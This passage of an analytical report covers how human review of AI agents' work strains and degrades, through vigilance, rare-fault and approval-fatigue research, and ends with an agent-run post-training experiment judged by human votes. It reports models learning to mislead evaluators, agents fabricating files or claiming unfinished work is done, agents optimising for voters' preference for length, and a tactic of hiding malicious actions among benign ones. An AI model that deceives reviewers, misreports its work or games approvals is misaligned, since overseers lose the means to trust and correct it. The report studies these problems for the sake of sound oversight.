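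That reading is probably too strong. If an employee gives an agent a job at 5 p.m., the agent finishes at 8 p.m., and the employee looks at the result at 9 the next morning, the agent has waited for 13 of the session's 16 hours, or 81%, even though nobody was overloaded. Unless the study trims such gaps, nights and weekends count as waiting. An idle agent also costs very little, so it makes sense for an employee with ten sessions open to leave finished agents idle for a while instead of standing by for each one. A better measure would cover only working hours in which the employee was busy with other agents.

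The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether an agent's "work hours" include waiting. If they exclude it, as the name suggests, six hours of work come with another 24 hours of waiting, so the average employee has 30 hours of open sessions for every hour worked. If they include it, the agents do only 1.2 hours of actual work per employee hour.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which means building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, though its share of employees' time may differ. It takes time, but it may also have benefits. A good dashboard could cut the time a person needs to work out what an agent has been doing, and so raise the fan-out.

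Employees also spend more time in meetings, which is time they can't spend reviewing. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. The company roughly tripled in size over that year, which must explain part of the increase.

### Code review at Anthropic

Code is the clearest case of agents producing work faster than people can check it. Somebody other than the author normally reads a change before it goes into a company's shared code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' changes would need six hours to read eight times as much at the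 same speed. Anthropic calls the resulting bottleneck in human review a sign of Amdahl's law. It reports a similar problem outside engineering, where employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure is a more reasonable measure of how much there is to review, since reviewers have to read the useless lines as well as the useful ones. But repetitive code is quick to read, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic does not say how many changes are waiting or for how long, which would measure the bottleneck much more directly.

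Estimates of the real gain are lower than the eightfold rise in code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents would produce as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. This is only loosely comparable with Anthropic's figure, because the question was hypothetical and the staff work at another company. Work piling up at review could explain some of the difference between the rise in code and these estimates, but so could wordier code or a shortage of computing power.

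Financial Express reports that the workforce study found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in later deletions, bug-related removals, or reverted commits. This is mildly reassuring about code quality, but all three indicators depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a fault that a hurried reviewer missed might not be found for months.

Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It sells the agents, its staff feel pressure to use them for everything, and two of the study's four authors work there. The authors caution that other employers couldn't copy many of its practices, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes.

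### Software teams elsewhere

Outside the AI companies, there is good evidence that output has grown, but much less evidence about review. GitHub, the site where most of the world's software developers keep their code, received about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The number of people able to review code can't have risen fourteenfold, but many of those commits belong to personal projects that never had a reviewer, so commit counts overstate the shortage of reviewers.

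In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The slow part of the job used to be finding flaws and is now patching them, which for many programs falls to the same few maintainers as before.

Ordinary users of coding agents seem to cope partly by approving actions in advance. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without asking permission for any action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Some of these experienced users have presumably learned which jobs are safe to leave alone, and others may just be tired of approving actions. Many will still look at the finished work, but users who approve actions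 in advance make fewer judgments along the way, so the agent waits less.

### What would proper review take?

Technical staff don't have time to read everything Claude writes for them. According to Financial Express, the workforce study estimates that an engineering or research employee would need 424 hours a week to read all the output of their interactive Claude sessions, and a week has only 168. The estimates are 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales. Both are close to a full working week, whereas the study's headline finding is that non-technical employees would need half of one. Finance and sales may use Claude more than other non-technical departments, or the two calculations may average over different people.

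An engineer who spent 20 hours a week reading an agent's output would get through less than 5% of it. Much of it is routine steps and abandoned attempts, so nobody needs to read every line, but the engineer would miss any important mistakes in the unread part.

The independent test of open-ended research, in which the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, gives some idea of how long a thorough check takes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Among other things, they found that the agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day and had ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time. The two runs lasted up to six days each, or at most 288 hours in total, so the analysis took more than one human hour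 for every three hours of running time.

At that rate, for every hour an Anthropic employee works, it would take about two hours to analyze the agents' six hours of work. In research, where agents work 19 hours for each employee hour, it would take over six. Routine review wouldn't have to be nearly as thorough, because the rate comes from researchers studying a new kind of failure.

Agents need less help per task as they improve. OpenAI estimates that the share of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The other 65% still failed or needed a person. Some of the unaided successes also need human work, because assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

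Agent time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. If the number of tasks grew at the same rate, and agents did about as well in May as in March, each researcher had roughly eight times as many failed or assisted tasks in October as in May. The true multiple is probably lower, because agents now take on longer tasks and researchers may abandon some failures without looking into them. But under the same two assumptions, the number of failed or assisted tasks per researcher would have stayed level only if the share of tasks that failed or needed a person had fallen to about 8%.

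## Why do judgments get worse when people are asked for more of them?

A team that can't keep up with its agents could ask its reviewers to check more items a day, but their judgments would probably get worse. People who check things for a living tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and they often agree with a machine that has already given its answer. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1940s in radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists and others. The studies of people supervising AI agents are mostly from 2026, and they are small or rely on self-reports.

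### Long sessions

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines about 30 minutes into a shift, and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then reproduced the problem in a laboratory, where air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after the first half hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of attempts to explain it.

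Most of those attempts use signal detection theory, which describes a checker with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the checker can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the checker wants before reporting a fault. In the standard model, each item leaves an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from sound and faulty items follow two bell curves whose centres lie d′ standard deviations apart, and the checker reports a fault when the impression exceeds a threshold. The threshold lies c above the midpoint between the curves. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

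share of faults caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of sound items wrongly reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the checker misses 16% of faults and wrongly reports 16% of sound items. If c rises to 0.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%. The checker can still tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before, but is less willing to report a fault.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a change in the criterion, while others from the same years found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the time. Someone daydreaming reports neither real faults nor false ones, and in the data this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of a changed criterion and lower sensitivity.

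Judgments seem to decline less among skilled people doing real work than among people in laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of over a million women in England. The experts detected as many cancers at the end of a run of 200 women as at the start, although such a run took most of them more than two hours. By the end, they also called back 3.2% of women for further tests instead of 4.7%, and took 55 seconds per woman instead of 74. Easier cases at the end can't explain this, because in one arm of the trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern. However, a Norwegian study found a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases.

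The English experts set their own pace, took breaks when they wanted, and knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. A reviewer with a dozen agents waiting has less control over the pace. Even so, the mammography data strongly suggest that an hour or two of continuous review doesn't necessarily ruin judgment.

### When faults are rare

There is stronger evidence that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

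*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI work rarely get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that give it may overstate the shift in these reviewers.

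Reluctance to report rare faults can be rational. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, d′ is 2, and a reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best criterion is then ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, and the reviewer will miss 90% of the faults. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is zero, and the reviewer will miss only 16%. In a busy team, reviewers have an incentive to use the higher criterion, because a false alarm annoys a colleague the same afternoon, whereas a missed fault may surface months later or never.

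The effect also makes reviews less useful as agents get better. As an illustration, suppose reviewers read 1,000 changes and miss faults at the rates Wolfe found. If half of the changes are faulty, they catch 465 faults and miss 35. If 1% are faulty, they catch seven and miss three. The better agents still leave fewer faults in the system, but reviewers now read 1,000 changes to catch seven faults, and they miss 30% of the faults instead of 7%.

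### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms alongside an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists got 79.7% right and the most experienced got 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so experience helped a lot but did not eliminate the bias.

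People can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. An assistant that is usually right can improve the average result and still make people worse at catching its mistakes. People can also trust an AI too little. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone.

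The main reason to ask people for judgments in a self-improvement loop is to find the cases where the AI is wrong, so those cases matter more than the average. They may become harder to find as people use the AI more. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on the author's own experiments, reports that people relied increasingly on assistants that gave direct answers. When the assistants later went wrong, those people were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

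### Losing the skill to check

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation affects operators in industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work, so operators get less practice. They still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need the skills they have stopped using.

A recent before-and-after study of colonoscopy found that after AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. But this is a single study, and the patients or the workload may have changed as well. Sánchez concludes that this research doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

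Researchers who leave experiment design to agents could lose skill in the same way. It might take years to notice, since their judgment would still seem fine to them and the agents would be improving.

### Approving what agents ask to do

Coding agents often stop to ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. After many such requests, reviewers pay less attention and start approving them routinely, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts take an hour and forty minutes. In 31 cases, the prompt gave users too little information, for instance by naming a routine-looking setup script without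 showing its contents. Reports like these can't be used to estimate how often approval works well, because people don't report commands that did no harm.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, almost as many as the 67% among the other developers. Reading a command before it runs matters because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the rest.

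The survey doesn't show that the number of requests caused the inattention, because each person took it only once and it didn't measure how many requests they received. Approving without a close look is also sometimes sensible, for example when an agent is working on a copy and can do no damage. According to usage records that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions in advance but also interrupt the agent more often. That looks more like a switch from checking every step to watching for trouble than like simple fatigue.

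The clicks alone don't show which of these explanations is right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and that tools shouldn't treat them as a sign of what the user wants. A model trained on such clicks may learn that people approve of things they never read.

Asking people to review more actions can even make a system less safe. Suppose agents propose 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter can pick out 50 suspicious ones that include nine of the ten. A reviewer who gets only those 50 catches 90% of the nine, or about eight, while a reviewer who gets all 100 is tired and catches 60% of the ten, or six. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain load and then gets steadily worse.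 In the simulation, protection rose and then fell as the system sent more actions for review, so the safest policy was to send only some of them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

Turan modelled fatigue and did not study people. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. How quickly real reviewers tire when approving agents' actions is unknown, and Turan knew of no study that had measured it.

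Running several agents adds the work of switching between them. In a 1995 experiment, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had people alternate between classifying letters and classifying digits. People were slower right after each switch, even when they knew it was coming and had time to prepare. The delay was only a fraction of a second, but a reviewer who returns to an agent after an hour probably loses far more time remembering what it was doing. The evidence on these longer interruptions is mostly self-reported. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Most of them (83%) also said that agents reduced their workload, so they may be doing less work overall but more of the tiring kind.

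### Work that only looks right

A rested and attentive reviewer can still approve bad work if its faults don't show. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch, such as a mishandled special case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

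Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits the idea that a single success is enough to make people less careful.

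Beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, reviewers need skill at the work itself, which Bainbridge expected automation to erode, and practice at supervising agents can't replace it.

People and machines also notice different kinds of faults. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person supervising a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the sub-agents introduced. Other agents also caught errors, often by reading code and logs, so these shares don't mean that the supervisor was careless. The person also checked whether the results made physical sense.

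Training can make the problem worse if it rewards work for looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the standard demonstration for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval, without asking them to deceive anyone, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some programs passed the simple tests people tried but failed on harder cases.

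Those models were far weaker than today's, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, which a growing backlog also creates. If reviewers have to clear twice as many items in a day, they have half as long for each, and an agent that learns from their approvals has more to gain from producing superficially convincing work.

Later work suggests that agents, too, can look more successful than they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or quietly replacing a source they couldn't open. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Neither finding shows that human feedback caused the behaviour, which is what Wen's experiment was designed to test.

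### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, put much of the blame on how companies build and deploy agents. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

1. Current agents ask a user to do several jobs at once. The user wants to get a task done, but also has to grant permissions, judge each step and foresee what could go wrong.
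2. Agents produce plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and present them in whatever form suits the agent's own process. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or code that passes its tests.
3. The longer people work like this, the less they practise the critical thinking and technical skills that oversight requires.
4. Developers then treat approvals as evidence of success and may train on them. Agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these attract even less scrutiny.

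Wen's experiment supports part of the fourth step by showing that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the whole cycle, in which the reviewers also get worse. The third step relies heavily on evidence from medicine, automation research and people's own accounts of feeling less engaged.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The objection is stronger than they allow, because experts in the mammography data read for hours without detecting fewer cancers. In the coding study, too, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after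 they had seen how their earlier solutions had done, though they had also had more practice by then. So people don't always get worse at supervising a machine as they do more of it. The outcome probably depends on whether they control the pace and find out about their mistakes, and many companies that use agents could arrange both.

### Which protections have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty protections, some for companies that build agents and others for companies that use them. The main ones address the problems above.

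| Problem | Proposed protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks | Breaks tested, with mixed results; rotation apparently untested on agent reviewers |
| Rare faults | Planted faults that reviewers should catch | Tested on image searches, with mixed results |
| Automation bias | Judging before seeing the AI's view | Tested with AI advice, but not on long agent tasks |
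| Approval fatigue | Fewer requests, with limits set in advance | Simulated |
| Constant interruptions | Batching related actions into one review | Indirect survey evidence |
| Fading skill | Regular work without AI | Proposed |

In Mackworth's laboratory, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline. Telling people how they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. The benefit of breaks is less clear in real workplaces. In one study, airport screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time caught the same share of simulated threats as screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks. In the English mammography data, experts called back more healthy women just after a break, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the expert chooses. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced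 breaks, which seems a worse idea for skilled reviewers who can judge when they need one.

Planted faults have been tested most directly. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor their staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding images that always contained a target, followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in another experiment, the students got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared among the planted ones. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, where the most worrying faults may be of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

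Chen and Howe (2016) had a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared two people reading every image with one person reading real and planted images, which takes the same total effort. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the single readers caught more simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in accuracy. Planting faults seems to make people readier to object, which may still be worthwhile if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

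Planted faults can also measure how good a reviewer is, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 10 points takes about 80 planted faults, and each one uses review time and has to be removed before release.

Several other remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, nor did showing them half the image at a time or using an eye tracker to point out the parts they hadn't looked at. Kunar and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. An honest reminder of why the task mattered medically also reduced misses, and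 it is easy to try.

Judging first means reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor them. Mitchell and colleagues draw the idea from experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and they note early evidence that systems that reduce overreliance are less popular. Judging first suits short questions, such as which of two answers is better. A reviewer can't redo six hours of an agent's research before reading the report, but could write down beforehand what result would count as a success.

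The obvious response to approval fatigue is to send fewer requests, provided the system drops the right ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest fixing in advance what an agent may do without asking, adding automatic checks, and batching, where the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for batching. Developers who inspected such lists of changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. But 55% of developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over many files, so a batch has to stay small enough to understand.

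Practice time has the least evidence behind it, though the coding study suggests that skill matters a great deal. An engineer who works without AI one day in ten loses a tenth of their review time, and nobody has measured how much skill this preserves.

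## What happened when agents improved models using a limited supply of human votes?

Huang and colleagues ran the RSI Arena experiment to find out whether agents can learn from the people who use their models. In October 2026, ten AI agents each received a few hundred human votes on a model they had trained, and had three days to improve it. In people's ratings, eight of the ten models then moved closer to a professionally built assistant, but it isn't clear that the votes were the reason.

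### Six days of training without people

All ten agents started with the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A base model continues text but isn't yet an assistant, and this one had never learned to end its answers. The agents' job was post-training, the later phase of training that turns a base model into something people can use.

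Each agent ran on a different frontier model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Stage 1 they had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) and $300 for their own model calls. They chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. They were instructed to produce the strongest model possible, to be judged on hidden tests and by people, with no mention of safety. People kept the computers running and stepped in once, to cap memory use after the agents had reserved too much and left chips idle.

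All ten agents produced a working assistant. Each was judged by how much of the gap it closed between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant NVIDIA built from the same base model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 46.0, closing 61% of the gap. Across 12 benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest median of the ten agents, at 76%, and the lowest median was 32%.

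The agents had no human verdicts during these six days, so they chose between versions of their models using tests they wrote themselves, some with as few as eight prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because its model had correctly answered 59 of the agent's 60 test questions. It left 981 GPU-hours unused, and its model had closed only 41% of the benchmark gap. Yet voters later rated that model above two whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each, so it isn't clear that stopping early lowered its rating much.

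### How people voted

Voting ran for four days at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online. A visitor wrote a question or drew one from a bank, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and voted for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then revealed the models' names.

Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. That left 1,291 of 1,685 votes: 1,003 for one of the models, 159 ties and 129 "both are bad". They also included comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters got 100 of 102 right. So people weren't clicking at random, although an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong dose late in a long answer.

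During Stage 1, the agents made 43,966 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, or 34 for every accepted vote. Most tool calls don't need a human verdict, but the agents also nominated 81 versions as candidates for their final model, and people judged only the last one from each agent. Comparing every nomination with the same agent's previous one would have taken 71 contests. Even if each new version were 100 rating points better, confirming that would have taken 98 decisive votes per contest, or about 7,000 in total, seven times what the arena collected.

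### A preference for length

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Lists and bold text also seemed to help answers win in Stage 1.

The main ratings therefore adjust for style, using a method from the public leaderboard Arena.ai. It adds a style bonus S to the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that voters prefer A:

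P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + S)/400))

D is the rating gap, and S depends on how the two answers differ in length, headers, list items and bold text. The votes determine the ratings and the size of each bonus together. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation got a bonus of about 29 rating points in Stage 1 and about 68 in Stage 2, enough for an otherwise equal answer to win 60% of votes.

With this adjustment, the Astra-trained model and NVIDIA Instruct were nearly tied in Stage 1, at 1,095 and 1,094. Without it, NVIDIA Instruct led by 21 points.

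Neither version is obviously the right one. A longer answer may contain padding, or it may contain the explanation the person wanted. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so it may take away credit a thorough answer deserves. It also doesn't account for other voter habits. Earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite found that people favour flattery and notice fewer errors in confident answers.

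### What changed in three more days

In Stage 2, each agent continued from its own model, with another 72 hours, 500 GPU-hours and $150. It also received the accepted comparisons involving that model (213 to 276 per agent), each with the question, both answers and the vote. Nobody told the agents about the preference for length or any other pattern.

A new two-day arena then collected 1,319 accepted votes comparing the ten updated models with each other and with NVIDIA Instruct, which hadn't changed. Because the old and new versions were never compared directly, Huang and colleagues measured progress by how much each model's gap with NVIDIA Instruct changed between the two arenas. The DeepSeek-trained model, for example, was 207 points behind in Stage 1 and 35 behind in Stage 2, a gain of 172.

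The table shows median answer length in tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The harmful-compliance score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. An AI judge scores how much useful help a model gives in response, so lower scores are safer.

| Agent | How it used the comparisons | Answer length | Adjusted gain | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Trained on preferred answers | 61 → 508 | +172 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
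| Step 5 Preview | Trained on preferred answers | 326 → 322 | +98 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342 → 460 | +68 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Trained on preferred answers | 269 → 375 | +60 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Trained on preferred–rejected pairs | 358 → 382 | +45 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Trained on preferred–rejected pairs | 454 → 401 | +10 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
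| GLM-5.3 | Trained on preferred answers | 523 → 414 | +9 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote answers, then trained on them | 519 → 305 | +6 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Trained on preferred–rejected pairs | 394 → 468 | −13 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Trained on preferred–rejected pairs | 335 → 322 | −14 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

The median gain was 28 points. Without the style adjustment, seven of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct, with a median gain of about 32 points, so the overall result doesn't depend much on the adjustment, but individual results do. The Astra-trained model, which now wrote much shorter answers, held its place with the adjustment but fell back 72 points without it.

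Benchmark scores barely moved, with the median model closing another 2 percentage points of the gap to NVIDIA Instruct. The models that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on benchmarks (the rank correlation was −0.19). With only ten models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link in either direction could still exist. Benchmark progress correlated fairly well with adjusted human ratings in Stage 1 (0.72), but much less in Stage 2 (0.30). WildBench, a benchmark where an AI judge rates chat answers, matched the human ratings most closely in both stages.

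### What the agents learned from so few votes

The votes contained very little information. GLM-5.3's model had 106 wins, 72 losses, 34 ties and 24 verdicts of "both are bad". With those proportions, a vote conveys at most about 1.8 bits on average, so all 236 hold no more than about 420 bits. That is about as much information as 80 words of English, at roughly one bit per character.

The agents could learn much more from each comparison than which answer lost, because it came with the full text of the question and both answers. An agent that reads the losing answer may see that it broke off mid-sentence, and then look for the same fault elsewhere. According to Huang and colleagues, the agents noticed incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that ended too early, and changed their data and training to fix them. GPT-6 Astra relied on this kind of reading more than the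 other agents did. It used 170 of its 213 comparisons and wrote just 76 corrected answers, then trained the model on those and on 988 older answers, which were included to keep the model from drifting.

But the agents also learned how voters like responses to look. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and it changed its model's standing instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and model versions. By the agent's own measurement, this reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did. A loop that keeps optimising against such a reward model could end up rewarding little besides length. Huang and colleagues found no sign that agents had tried to persuade voters or tamper with the voting.

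Both kinds of lesson probably contributed to the largest gain, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash achieved. In Stage 1, the model it trained came last, and half of that model's answers were 61 tokens or shorter, only a few sentences. DeepSeek then set aside 65 of its 230 comparisons for testing. It took the winning answers from the other 165, repeated them 60 times in a broad mix of training data, and rewrote the model's standing instructions. The median answer grew to 508 tokens. The model's rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct rose by 305 points without the style adjustment and by 172 with it, so style accounts for an estimated 133 points. The other 172 may well include some benefit from length too, because the formula only estimates an average effect and very short answers often can't answer a question properly.

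A large gain didn't require longer answers, as the Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers of almost the same length. But four of the five models whose answers got longer gained at least 45 points after the adjustment, compared with only the Step-trained model among the other five.

### More popular and less safe

The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters while its harmful-compliance score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its benchmark score also fell from 57% to 39% of the gap, mostly because 1,435 of its 1,584 answers on the graduate-level science test lacked the final "Answer:" line that the scoring program looks for, up from 80 in Stage 1.

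MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not use the human votes to train the model that became less safe. It trained the model on the model's own answers to public chat prompts and mathematics problems, and chose between versions by their accuracy in mathematics. Three of the models that were trained on votes became clearly safer on the same measure, including the one DeepSeek trained.

The case shows that voters' ratings can rise while a model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. Visitors mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and help with mathematics. If hardly anyone asks how to do something dangerous, a developer can't learn from the votes how the model would respond. More votes on the same kinds of question wouldn't fix this, so the developer would have to test the model on dangerous requests separately.

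Safety problems had also appeared before any agent saw a vote. After Stage 1, the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse gave more harmful help than the base model. The agents were never asked to make the models safe, so the results are little evidence of what they could have done if asked.

### Did the votes cause the improvement?

RSI Arena can't separate the effect of the votes from that of three more days of work, because no agent repeated Stage 2 without feedback. Each agent also ran only once, so nobody knows how much its result would vary between attempts. The closest case to a control is MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose model had the third-largest gain without training on the votes. One model is a weak control, but it shows that a gain of this size can occur without such training.

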